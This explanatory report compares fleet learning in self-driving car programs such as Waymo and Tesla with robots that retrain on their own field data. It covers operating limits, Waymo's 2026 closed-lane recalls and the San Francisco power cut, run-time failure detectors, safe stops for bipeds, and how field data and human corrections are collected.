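# Safety lessons from self-driving car fleets for robots that retrain on their own field data

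## How cars and robots learn from their own operation

Fleet learning means improving one shared model with data that many machines gather in service, then sending the new model back to all of them. Self-driving car companies have worked this way for more than a decade. Makers of humanoid and other general-purpose robots now do the same with machines that load sheet metal, stock shelves and fold laundry, and in some trials they replace the model within hours. The car companies have learned to set in advance where a car may drive, search their logs for bad driving, test each new model before it goes out, and report crashes to regulators. A company that retrains its robots on what they do in customers' factories, shops and homes has to decide which of these practices to copy, because some only make sense on roads.

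Self-driving cars and robots both run on a policy, the trained function that turns what the machine observes into what it does. In a car, the policy is part of an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that does all the driving within stated conditions without needing a human driver. In robots, the policy is increasingly a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the milk in the cooler" and outputs motor actions. VLA models are a type of embodied foundation model, a large model pretrained on broad data that controls a physical machine across many tasks.

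*Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) writes the robot's policy as $\pi(A_t \mid o_t)$. The observation $o_t$ at time $t$ consists of the images, the instruction and the robot's joint readings, and $A_t$ is a "chunk" of the next $H$ actions. Many robots carry out a chunk before they plan again, so an error at the start of a reach can last until the chunk ends.

### One missed grasp, six steps

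The loop has six steps: operate, record, select, retrain, test and release. Suppose a two-armed robot is restocking a shop's cooler and misses a carton of milk.

*Operate.* The gripper closes a centimetre too far left and the carton tips over. This attempt is a rollout, which is a recorded attempt at a task by the policy, successful or not. The cameras now show a carton lying against the lip of the shelf, a situation that was rare in the policy's training data, which was mostly smooth demonstrations by skilled operators. This difference between the situations a model was trained on and those it now meets is called distribution shift. It tends to get worse by itself. Yun, of the data-tools vendor Voxel51, describes how a small grasping error puts the robot in an unfamiliar position, which makes the next prediction harder, until the errors pile up and the attempt fails. In the shop, a person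 makes an intervention, which means taking over from the machine or correcting it. Here the person takes over by remote control and stands the carton up.

The robot records and uploads the images, the instruction, the joint positions, the actions, the stretch under human control and the outcome. The outcome label can be very crude. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built at the Chinese robot maker AgiBot. Its label is 1 if the episode succeeded and 0 if it didn't.

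Most of a day's recordings show nothing new, so the company has to select the ones worth training on. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, uses a model it calls the Critic to flag poor driving in its logs, according to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). With robots, the visible failure may come long after its cause. AgiBot's web post *Learning while Deploying* (2026) gives the example of brewing tea, where a failure near the end may result from a poor grasp much earlier. Similarly, if a robot gripped a carton crookedly and dropped it half a minute later, a search for dropped cartons would find the drop but not the grasp that caused it.

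*Retrain.* Engineers can't just add the rollout to the demonstrations, because copying it would teach the policy to miss again. Physical Intelligence, a US company that builds VLA models, makes this point about its own robots and trains them in two other ways. It uses the operator's correction to show the policy what to do after the carton tips. It also uses reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, to rate the policy's own actions by how the attempt turned out and push the policy toward the better ones. Similarly, when Waymo's driving is flagged, the company generates better alternatives to what the car did and trains on those.

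Engineers can test the new policy by running it on the old recording and checking whether it now aims at the carton. But the recording can't react to what the policy does. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* compares this "open-loop" test to walking around inside a video, where the traffic moves but doesn't react to you. In a closed-loop test, the model's actions change what it meets next. If the new policy nudges the carton and the carton slides, the policy has to respond to the slide. A closed-loop test therefore requires either a simulator with realistic friction or a real robot and many cartons.

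*Release.* The company sends the new policy to every robot in the fleet, including those in shops that have never stocked that carton. Robots that never made the mistake get the fix, but they also get any new fault the retraining introduced, such as a grip that is now too firm for yoghurt pots. Unless the company staggers the release, all the robots get the fault at the same time.

### Who runs such loops in late 2026

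Waymo has described how its cars learn from their own driving in more detail than most companies have. By August 2026, its cars had driven more than 200 million miles without a driver. The fleet had about 4,000 cars in October, with 20,000 planned by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). The service had reached 14 cities by September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). State data for California show 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, about 51,000 a day (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Nearly half of the miles now carry no passenger, so ride counts understate how much the cars drive.

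Tesla has fewer driverless cars to learn from, though it also learns from the cars its customers drive. Earlier in 2026, InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* reported that Tesla's robotaxis were still operating only in Austin, and that only a limited number of them ran without a human monitor. In China, Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide also run driverless taxis.

Robot numbers need more care because companies often count the robots they have built, and a robot that has left the factory isn't necessarily supplying data to a shared model. AgiBot (2026) says it built its 15,000th robot in June 2026, and Gasgoo's *AGIBOT Reports Nearly RMB 2 Billion in H1 Revenue* (2026) says it built its 20,000th in September. These robots work on production lines, greet hotel guests, direct traffic and perform for tourists. In November, Yicai Global's *China's Swancor Hits Limit Up as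 Robot Output Reaches 10,000 Units* (2026) reported that a firm AgiBot owns had made 10,000 consumer robots in under two months. Yet AgiBot planned to reach only 100 robots by the third quarter of 2026 for a factory system that combines reinforcement learning with simulated checks, and the learning trial by Wang and colleagues used 16. Unitree, another Chinese maker, had built about 18,000 humanoids by August, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026), but that figure also doesn't show how many supply data to a shared model.

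The US company Figure describes each humanoid it builds as a data-collection engine and says its production line now makes one an hour. The best-documented job for its robots was at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where an earlier model loaded sheet metal for welding. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that the work involved more than 1,250 hours of running time and more than 90,000 parts over 11 months. BMW Group also gives a count of 30,000 cars but says the work lasted ten months. With every car on the road, Waymo's current fleet would log 1,250 hours in under twenty minutes.

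Physical Intelligence has trained robots on their own attempts at folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes. 1X makes a humanoid for homes, Agility Robotics has one that carries containers in warehouses, and Tesla is developing its Optimus humanoid. Current figures for the size of these fleets are hard to find. Even the large robot makers have little experience per task compared with Waymo's mileage, because their machines do so many different jobs. They can't yet make a safety argument that needs the equivalent of a hundred million miles of one activity.

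### Freezing the model, or updating it at work

A Waymo car doesn't change its model on the road. Most self-driving car programs freeze a version of the model, test it, and release it only if it passes. Waymo uses reinforcement learning in simulation, where a failed experiment wastes only computer time. Waymo deploys an improved model only after evaluating it with the simulator, the Critic and its safety framework.

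Some robot research keeps updating the policy while the robots work instead of freezing it before deployment. In the trial by Wang and colleagues, a central computer sent a new shared policy to the robots every 50 training steps during four-hour runs, and the published procedure includes no test between training and sending. They argue that the usual cycle of collecting data, training and deploying adapts too slowly when conditions shift. Their paper places Physical Intelligence's method in this slower, cyclical category. AgiBot also promotes fast learning, and has told The Robot Report that its robots can pick up a new skill on a production line within tens of minutes.

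Fast updates are easy to justify when a mistake tips over one carton and an operator is standing by to step in, as in AgiBot's trial. They become harder to justify as people come within reach. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), a Waymo executive made the general point that a user can refresh the page after a chatbot's mistake but can't undo a physical machine's mistake that way. Fast updates also make test results go out of date, because if the policy changes all morning, the version running at noon is not the one that passed a test at nine. A company that updates this fast has to rely on safeguards outside the policy, such as a fixed limit on force or a person with a stop button, or else update more slowly.

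### What separates robots from cars

At least six differences between self-driving cars and robots make it harder to apply the car industry's safety work to a robot policy that retrains on data from its own operation. Some suppliers to both industries see little difference between the two. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Physical AI Takes Functional Safety Cues From Automotive*, a director at the chip company Rambus calls a self-driving car a robot with wheels and expects the car industry's work on safety and security to translate directly, which may well be right for microchips.

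The most basic difference is the task. Cars only drive, and they do so under traffic laws that apply to every road user. Every car in a fleet must stop at a red light, so a company can check millions of recorded miles against the same rule. A robot may stock shelves in the morning and wipe tables in the afternoon, and no statute specifies how hard it should wipe. Robots have safety standards, including ISO 10218 for industrial robots and ISO 13482 for personal care robots. But a security analyst at Keysight, an electronics test company, says in the same article that regulation is less defined for robots than for cars. An engineer at the chip designer Imagination adds that some standards expressly exclude AI from high-integrity functions.

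Driving also has an established human benchmark for harm. Police and insurers have counted human drivers' crashes for generations, so Waymo can compare its own serious-injury crashes with theirs. There is no such figure for how often a shop worker drops a jar or knocks a customer's elbow per thousand items shelved. Robot work also lacks a settled unit of exposure, the measure of use needed to turn incident counts into rates. AgiBot has proposed a measure called the "Worken", which Gasgoo describes as a combination of active robots, autonomous working hours and output efficiency. The Worken measures productivity, but the autonomous hours it includes could partly serve as a unit of exposure for robots, as miles do for cars.

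Cars and robots also differ in how safely they can stop. A car in trouble can usually brake or pull over. This is its fallback, the action a machine takes to reduce risk when it fails or leaves its intended conditions. A stopped car can still be in the way, but it stays upright. A two-legged robot has to keep working its joints to stand, so if it loses power it may fall on someone nearby. Wheels or a bolted base solve the balance problem, but stopping can still be dangerous if the robot is pouring hot water.

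Manipulation also requires contact. A car should touch nothing but the road, so nearly every contact is worth investigating. Robots touch things all day as part of their work, so a program has to decide which contacts to flag based on how hard they were and what the robot touched. Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy, recommends limits on torque, speed and force to protect workers near robot arms, much as cars have limits on steering and braking. Contact also makes testing harder. Yun notes that friction, soft materials and the feel of a grip are much harder to simulate faithfully than the motion of vehicles. Yun's employer sells data tools to robot companies and benefits if data looks difficult, but that doesn't change the physics.

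Robots also work inside homes, where they film bedrooms and medicine cabinets instead of the public streets that cars film. They work around children and guests who never agreed to be filmed, usually with no trained supervisor in the room. Homes differ in small ways that affect how well a robot grips objects. AgiBot gives the example of a kitchen where the counter is slightly higher than in the lab and the cocktail shaker is transparent.

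The last difference is that robots' bodies vary more than cars' do, so "the fleet" is a looser idea for robots. Waymo is moving from Jaguars to Zeekr vans and Hyundais, and each change of vehicle takes work, but all of them have four wheels and a steering system. Kadam and Parsa's survey covers models for single arms, pairs of arms, humanoids, four-legged robots and drones. One widely used research collection pools more than a million recorded trajectories from 22 kinds of robot. Pooling can help, but a correction learned on one gripper may be useless or wrong for a hand with five fingers.

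Robot companies do have an advantage in testing. Many robots are slow and light compared with a car, and most of their mistakes hurt nobody, so companies can run some tests on real machines that car companies have to leave to simulators. For example, a company can have an arm reach for the same carton two hundred times overnight in an empty room and count the misses. A car company can't repeat near misses with real pedestrians this way.

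### Three verdicts

The practices of self-driving car programs fall into three groups. Some carry over to robots unchanged because they don't depend on anything specific to driving. One example is keeping a record of which model version ran on which machine, and when. Others serve a purpose that still applies to robots, but some part of them needs rebuilding. Limits on where a machine may work make sense for robots, for example, but a map of permitted streets can't define them. The rest don't carry over because they rely on something robots lack, as a comparison with human crashes per mile does.

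The verdict on a practice can also depend on the type of robot. It may be different for an arm bolted down in a fenced factory cell than for a walking robot in someone's kitchen.

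## Setting limits on where the machine works, and what it does outside them

A car company starts by listing the conditions in which its driverless cars may work, which engineers call the operational design domain (ODD). The list usually covers places, types of road, speeds, times of day and weather. For example, according to Automotive Fleet's *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2018), Waymo's first California permit for testing without anyone behind the wheel let the cars drive day and night on city streets, rural roads and highways with limits up to 65 miles an hour, inside an area shaded on a map.

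The company can enforce some of these limits without relying on the car's perception. Routing software can block trips outside the map, and staff can bring the fleet in before a storm. Other limits work only if the car detects the condition they cover. The map may not show a lane closed for one night, for example, so a limit on entering closed lanes fails if the cameras or the model miss the cones.

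When its cars' perception falls short, a company can set cruder limits on where and when they drive. In spring 2026, Waymo found that its cars might slow down for a flooded lane on a faster road without stopping. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), published by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, describes the defect. The report is part of a recall, a formal notice that a product has a safety defect and that the company will remedy it. Waymo didn't yet have a full remedy. NHTSA (2026) noted in its reply that Waymo had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps in the meantime, and that all affected cars had those changes by 20 April.

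Officials can also redraw the limits while the cars are out. Sierra Daily News describes California rules that let local emergency officials declare a temporary no-entry zone, which cars already inside have to leave. The *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the permits, explains that the state may also send driverless trucks on emergency detours off their normal routes. A vehicle therefore needs to behave sensibly in conditions its maker didn't choose.

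For the robot restocking a cooler, an operational design domain (ODD) would have to specify the aisle, the products and their weights, the maximum grip force, and whether customers may come within reach. Software can check the aisle against a floor plan, but the robot has to perceive nearly everything else, including a toddler under the shelf. Factories have traditionally avoided this problem with a fence, which keeps people out of reach whether or not the robot can see them. Agility's humanoids worked behind physical barriers until this year, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026).

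### Four kinds of distribution shift

An ODD is partly a guess about which situations the training data cover. The guess can go wrong in at least four ways, and a map helps with only one of them.

New places are the easiest to control, because the company decides when to enter them. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo carries out each expansion in steps, including closed-course trials and phased tests on public roads. A robot company could do the same with a new shop, but homes would be harder because each customer's home is a new place.

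Rare events happen even inside the permitted area. Police may weave across a freeway to hold back traffic, or a jar may shatter in a robot's gripper. Nobody can list all such events in advance, and a large fleet will meet many of them. Over Waymo's 200 million driverless miles, an event that happens once in a million miles would have happened about 200 times.

Surroundings also change after the company has mapped them or trained the machine on them, as when roadworks close a lane or a shop moves its shelves for Christmas. An ODD that only lists approved places doesn't account for these changes, because the place is still on the list.

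The machine's own behaviour causes the remaining kind of shift, as when one poor grasp leads to another. Something similar can happen across a fleet. If one robot packs a shelf more tightly than people do, the next robot finds a shelf that no person would have left. Retraining can also cause this shift, since a policy that acts differently will meet different situations. The company needs limits on what the machines do, and sometimes on how many of them work in one spot, because a list of permitted places doesn't address this kind of shift.

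### Closed lanes, April to November 2026

Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway work zones once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved the cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked off a closed freeway lane. Waymo told the regulator, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), that the driving system had put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

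The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day, and in June Waymo recalled 3,871 driving systems. The new software was supposed to recognise construction zones better, weigh them more heavily against other hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for staff to help a car that had strayed into a zone. It began the update on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June.

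The fix didn't work, and Waymo counted eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo updated its software the same day to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. On 9 November, three more cars drove into lanes crews had coned off. Wilkins (2026) takes this sequence from the recall notice in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*.

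California's DMV can restrict one part of a company's permit without suspending the rest. From 11 November it barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". The order became public on 17 November, and Waymo said it had also restricted freeway driving in its other markets. It had been offering freeway rides in five areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). On 19 November, before it had a remedy ready, Waymo filed a recall of 4,488 vehicles over closed lanes. The figure of 3,871 that also appears in reports is for the June recall.

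Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The company called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and pointed to its claim of 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. That figure matters, but it doesn't answer the DMV's objection, because it averages over every mile the cars drive, and road crews work on foot in a very small share of those miles. A fleet can be much safer than human drivers overall and still be too dangerous near road crews.

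The case also shows why it is hard to enforce a limit through perception. To stay out of a closed lane, a car had to recognise the closure, and the June filing named recognition as one possible fault. A ban on freeways rules out many useful trips, but it works because Waymo can enforce it with a map alone. Before Waymo's cars return to freeways, the DMV wants proof that the system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. That seems the right requirement after two updates that didn't solve the problem, especially as federal investigators are asking a similar question about Waymo's fix for cars passing stopped school buses.

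### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025), and traffic signals went dark across the city. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. A car may also request remote assistance, which is advice or information from a person elsewhere, to confirm that its choice is safe.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. But their requests for confirmation spiked, creating a backlog, and the slow answers caused some cars to add to the congestion. Waymo paused its service in the area, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

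Waymo product director Chinmay Jain told a city hearing that the cars had coped with the early stages of the power outage but that requests piled up as it lasted into the evening, according to The Voice of San Francisco. *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* describes one wait of 53 minutes. In its filing to the state utilities commission, San Francisco listed three events in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response.

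Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune that this was a failure of operational management, not software. He is partly right, because the cars could mostly cross a dark junction, but the rule for when to ask for help was also part of the system. Waymo said it had set up these checks early in its deployment and was now refining them to match its scale. Every car used the same model and followed the same rule, so dark junctions prompted the same request all over the city. Human taxi drivers would have disagreed about which junctions were safe, and few would have called their office for help. The shared model also helped with the repair, because Waymo could send information about outages to the whole fleet in one update.

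Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, pointed out that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others. Staff may have to free particular cars first to clear such a jam, which is difficult if the remote-assistance system treats each car as a separate case.

### Detecting failure while the robot works

A robot that can't look up most of its limits on a map needs another way to notice that an attempt is going wrong. Researchers have developed run-time failure detectors, which score the attempt at each moment and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold.

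The simplest scores measure uncertainty. A policy that samples its actions can produce several different chunks from the same observation, and the detector can measure how far they disagree. With $K$ sampled chunks, one such score is

$$u_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert A_t^{(k)} - \bar{A}_t \rVert^2,$$

where $\bar{A}_t$ is their average. If half of the samples reach to the left of a fallen carton and half to the right, $u_t$ is high. If all of them reach confidently for a cardboard display carton, it is low, and the robot goes ahead with the wrong object.

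Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, addressed this blind spot with two detectors. One caught erratic movement by checking whether each new chunk agreed with the last. The other, a vision-language model, checked for a robot moving smoothly without making progress. Together they caught 18% more failures than either did alone.

Other detectors learn to recognize failures. Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE*, trained one on the internal features of VLA models, using both successful and failed rollouts. It could detect failures on tasks missing from its training data, which matters for a robot that does many jobs. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, trained a detector only on successful rollouts, and it flags anything too different from them. This avoids the need to collect failures, but the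 detector can also flag a harmless change, such as a new brand of milk.

Both of these 2025 papers set their thresholds with conformal prediction. Suppose engineers record 99 successful attempts and note the highest score that each one reached. They sort the 99 numbers and put the threshold at the 95th. In general, with $n$ successes and a tolerated false-alarm rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest score. The chance that a new successful attempt sets off the alarm is then at most $\alpha$, here 5%. (Xu and colleagues let the threshold vary over the course of the task, since some moments are naturally less certain than others.)

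This guarantee limits false alarms but gives no figure for missed failures. It also assumes that the new attempt comes from the same mix of conditions as the 99, so it may not hold under distribution shift, when the detector is most needed. And it applies to only one version of the policy. Because AgiBot's trial updated the policy constantly, the engineers would have had to recalibrate such a detector repeatedly during each run.

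A detector of task failure can also miss harm, since a robot can hit a customer with its elbow while successfully shelving milk. Companies need a separate check for people and contact, however good the failure detector gets.

Even a well-calibrated detector raises false alarms that people have to handle. If 96 robots each make 20 attempts an hour, nearly all of them successful, a 5% false-alarm rate on those 1,920 attempts produces about 96 alarms an hour. At two minutes each, the alarms take 192 minutes of help per hour, or the work of 3.2 full-time helpers. Four helpers can keep up, but if the alarms arrive at random and handling times vary widely around two minutes, a robot waits about a minute and a half on average for help.

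Suppose an update makes all 96 robots stop together. The total work is still 192 minutes, but it arrives all at once, and four helpers need 48 minutes to clear it. A false-alarm rate of 1% would cut the everyday load to 0.64 of a helper, but clearing a simultaneous stop would still take 48 minutes. If the cause persists, it will take longer, because each robot that a helper restarts will soon stop again, much as a Waymo that got past one dark signal would meet another a few streets later. A company that plans its staffing from average alarm rates will fail to account for these simultaneous stops.

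### Stopping a car and stopping a biped

A robot has to do something safe while it waits in that queue. A self-driving car's usual fallback is to stop, but events in San Francisco showed that a stopped car can hold up a fire engine. Somebody also has to move the car. City officials and Waymo agreed at the hearing that the company relied too much on first responders for this, according to SFCTA, the city's transportation authority.

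A two-legged robot that loses power can fall violently. If a robot 1.7 metres tall tipped over like a rigid pole, starting two degrees off vertical, it would hit the floor after about a second and a half, with its head moving at roughly 7 metres per second. A robot whose joints go limp would fold up instead, but it could still land on a person crouching beside it. This problem has prompted work on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that have to balance actively.

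Older machine standards already allow for a gentler stop. IEC 60204-1, which covers the electrical equipment of machinery, lets a machine stop by cutting the power at once, by stopping under control and then cutting the power, or by stopping under control with the power still on. A biped generally needs one of the controlled stops because it has to reach a stable position before it loses power. A flat battery or a crashed computer is therefore a bigger problem for a biped than for an arm bolted to the floor.

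Agility's Digit 5, unveiled in September 2026, takes this approach. When its sensors pick up a person nearby, it can move away, stand still or sit down. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video from Agility in which the robot drops to its knees as someone comes round a corner. The company's chief technology officer says the response depends on what sort of human presence the robot detects. The robot also gives visual and audible warnings before it moves.

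Agility says its robots have logged more than 65,000 hours at customers' sites, but its earlier models had to work behind barriers, so a buyer can learn little from most of that experience about how the robots work beside people. Claims Journal also points out that legged humanoids are less predictable than similar robots on wheels and pose a greater risk near people. Sitting down leaves some problems unsolved, because a robot kneeling in front of a fire exit is an obstacle, and one carrying 50 pounds needs a way to handle the load.

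Sitting also takes time, so the robot has to notice people while they are far enough away for it to finish before they reach it. Standards for industrial robots commonly assume that people walk at 1.6 metres per second. If a robot needed 0.1 seconds to detect a person and two seconds to sit, the person would cover about 3.4 metres before it finished sitting. The robot's own movement adds to that distance. In a warehouse with blind corners, the robot may have to slow down before it can see anybody.

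The safest arrangement puts these responses in an independent safety controller, a separate computer with its own sensors that sits between the learned policy and the motors. The controller passes on a movement from the policy only if the speed, force and distance from people are within fixed limits. Otherwise it slows the robot or starts a controlled stop. The policy can't override the controller, so retraining the policy doesn't change these limits. Engineers still have to check that the controller can stop any new movements the policy has learned.

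The arrangement is weaker if the controller relies on a learned model to detect people. Agility says that Digit 5 uses AI algorithms to detect people and a software-based safety control to respond. If a company lets fleet learning update the person detector along with the policy, one bad update could damage both the robot's behaviour and the safeguard against it. The company should keep the detector frozen, and test and release any new version separately. A controller like this also would not catch mistakes that involve no unusual speed or force, such as putting bleach on the shelf with the milk.

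### Which of these limits robots can copy

Robot companies can copy, unchanged, the practice of writing down limits and tightening them as soon as something goes wrong. Waymo could take its whole fleet off freeways while it looked for a fix. A robot company should be able to switch off one task, product or type of site just as quickly, without waiting for a retrained model.

Robots need a different operational design domain (ODD) from cars, one built around tasks, objects, forces and people. The company should enforce as much of it as possible with fences, floor plans and fixed controllers, and expect the limits that depend on the robot's own perception to fail sometimes.

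Remote assistance can also work for these robots if the company has enough staff for times when every robot asks for help at once, or makes sure the robots can wait safely. In the example above, the last robot waits about 45 minutes. Digit 5's battery lasts 90 minutes, so a similar robot should sit down before it waits, because balancing for that long could use up a good part of its charge.

"Stop and wait" works for a bolted arm with empty hands and for most robots on wheels, but not for a biped, which can fall if it stops balancing. A home has no fence to keep people away from the robot, and often nobody there knows how to move it once it has stopped. Until companies can show that a biped sits down reliably around children and pets, a light robot on wheels is easier to justify using there.

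## Collecting field data and human corrections

A company can learn only from the driving or shelf-stocking it has recorded, and it can't keep everything. Tesla's fleet, mostly customers' cars, generates 500 years of driving data a day, according to EVBase's *Tesla unveils advanced AI and simulation tools to accelerate full self driving*. Car companies have therefore built tools to pick out the few useful moments. Robot companies need similar tools, but a robot's mistakes are harder to spot and its recordings are often more private.

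### How cars decide what to upload

An event trigger is a rule that saves a clip when a certain event happens, such as hard braking or a driver taking over from the software. By 2021 Tesla had more than 200 triggers for problems with its object detection, according to TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don't need lidar* (2021). Some saved clips when two cameras, or a camera and the radar, gave conflicting results. Others saved clips of situations that might need special care, such as tunnel entrances and cars with objects on top.

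Engineers can also search the fleet for more examples of a known problem. *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign* describes how Tesla's engineers noticed that Autopilot had trouble detecting partly hidden stop signs. One clue was that the boxes the software drew around these signs flickered. The engineers trained a detector on the examples they had, sent it to customers' cars to collect similar images, and got back tens of thousands.

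In the patent application *System and Method for Obtaining Training Data*, Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's AI work for several years, describes a way to run such a search with little extra computation. A small classifier scores the intermediate results that the car's neural network already computes on the way to its final output. The score helps determine whether the car uploads the clip.

In shadow mode, a candidate model runs in the car without controlling it, and engineers compare its output with what happened. Tesla compared a new network with the old one, the radar and the driver's behaviour. According to Dynamically Typed, the company went through this process seven times and ended up with a million 10-second videos, or about 116 days of footage, containing six billion labelled objects.

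Tesla had six billion objects to label, too many to do by hand, so it built software to do most of the work. Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy, quoted in AIwire (2023), described how the company combines clips from different cars into one reconstruction of a place, which software then uses to produce the labels. Labelling after the event also helps because later frames can show what was unclear in earlier ones. For example, a blur 80 metres away may be clearly recognisable as a cyclist at 10 metres.

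Waymo also uses automatic labelling. Its Critic checks for faults ranging from broken traffic laws to uncomfortable braking, and the company adds feedback from riders and communities. Waymo's account doesn't list its triggers or their thresholds, and outsiders don't know how many bad events either company's filters miss.

Event triggers carry over to robots with changes. Useful triggers might include a jolt at the wrist, a dropped object or a third try at the same grasp. Force thresholds have to depend on the task, because pressing a box flap shut takes a force that would crush a yoghurt pot. Automatic labelling is harder for robots because a picture of a hand holding a carton doesn't show how hard the hand is squeezing, so the robot has to measure grip force during the grasp.

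### Shadow mode for a robot hand

Shadow mode is most useful when a person is doing the same job as the model. Tesla has its customers' driving to compare against, but few people do shop work with a robot's body. Han, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-UMI*, got round this by giving people a handheld gripper fitted with a camera. While a person does the task, the policy predicts what it would do from the same images, without moving anything. The system then scores the disagreement:

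$$\mathrm{ES} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\rho(A^{(n)},H) - \frac{1}{2N(N-1)}\sum_{n\neq m}\rho(A^{(n)},A^{(m)}).$$

Here $H$ is the person's movement, the $A^{(n)}$ are $N=10$ movements sampled from the policy, and $\rho$ is the distance between two movements. The left-hand term measures how far the sampled movements are from the person's, and the right-hand term lowers the result when the samples are spread out.

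Suppose only sideways position matters. If all ten predictions land 10 centimetres to the left of the person's hand, the score is 10. If five land there and five match the person, the score is about 2.2. An uncertainty score of the kind used in failure detectors would be higher in the second case, so comparing the policy with a person can expose confident mistakes that such a score misses.

When the disagreement score passes a threshold, the person records a new demonstration from that point. Han and colleagues report that this collected data 5.63 times as fast as having people take over from a real robot. But because the policy never moves anything, the method only covers situations that people get into, and it may never include a carton tipped over the way the policy would tip it. Disagreement also doesn't always mean the policy is wrong, because there may be two good ways to pick up a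 carton.

### The mistakes that triggers miss

Triggers catch only what their designers thought to look for. Hesitation is easy to detect because the machine brakes, pauses or asks for help. Triggers may miss errors made without hesitation, such as when a car drives smoothly through a closed lane that it misclassifies as open, or a robot puts bleach beside the milk.

Suppose a robot fleet makes 1,000 mistakes in a month, half of them hesitant and half confident. Its triggers catch 90% of the hesitant mistakes and 1% of the confident ones, so engineers see 450 hesitant mistakes and 5 confident ones. They retrain the policy and eliminate every hesitant mistake. The next month the triggers catch 5 mistakes instead of 455. A manager who watches only the trigger count will see a 99% fall and think the problem is almost solved, but the total number of mistakes has fallen only by half.

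The company can correct for this by also keeping a random sample of the attempts that set off no trigger and having people review them. In the first month of the example, 545 mistakes set off no trigger. If the company keeps 1% of the attempts that set off no trigger, reviewers should find five or six mistakes, each representing about 100 mistakes. More generally, engineers can estimate the total number of mistakes as $\sum_i 1/p_i$, where the sum runs over the mistakes that reviewers find and $p_i$ is the probability that the company kept the recording of mistake $i$. To make this estimate possible, the company must save $p_i$ with each recording.

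Random samples are a poor way to find rare dangers. To be 95% confident that a fault occurs in fewer than one attempt in a thousand, reviewers must check about 3,000 attempts and find no faults. Companies therefore also need outside reports, such as the footage from bus-mounted cameras in Austin that showed Waymo cars passing stopped school buses. A shop robot could carry a phone number and a button for reporting problems. But people will report only what they notice, and in a home there may be nobody watching the robot.

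Random sampling can be used for robots without modification. It may be even more useful for robots than for cars, because most robot mistakes are too minor for anyone to report.

### Answers and takeovers

People also correct these machines during operation. Remote helpers usually give short answers, such as telling a car that a lane is blocked or suggesting a path around an obstacle, and the car decides whether to use the advice. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told US Senator Edward Markey that it records these sessions and reviews them to improve its product.

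Robot companies rely more on teleoperation, in which a person moves the machine directly. This produces much richer data, because every second is an example of what the policy should do. AgiBot's *SOP* (2026) describes a fleet that sends data from its own attempts and from human takeovers to a central learner. In one version, a person takes over when the robot is about to fail, so the corrections come from the situations the policy handles badly.

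These corrections can be wrong. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus after a remote helper gave it incorrect information. Yet every company the senator questioned had said its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. A wrong answer can do further damage if it becomes training data, because it then affects the whole fleet. Han and colleagues label all their newly collected demonstrations as good, which is reasonable with careful demonstrators in a lab but riskier with tired operators on a night shift.

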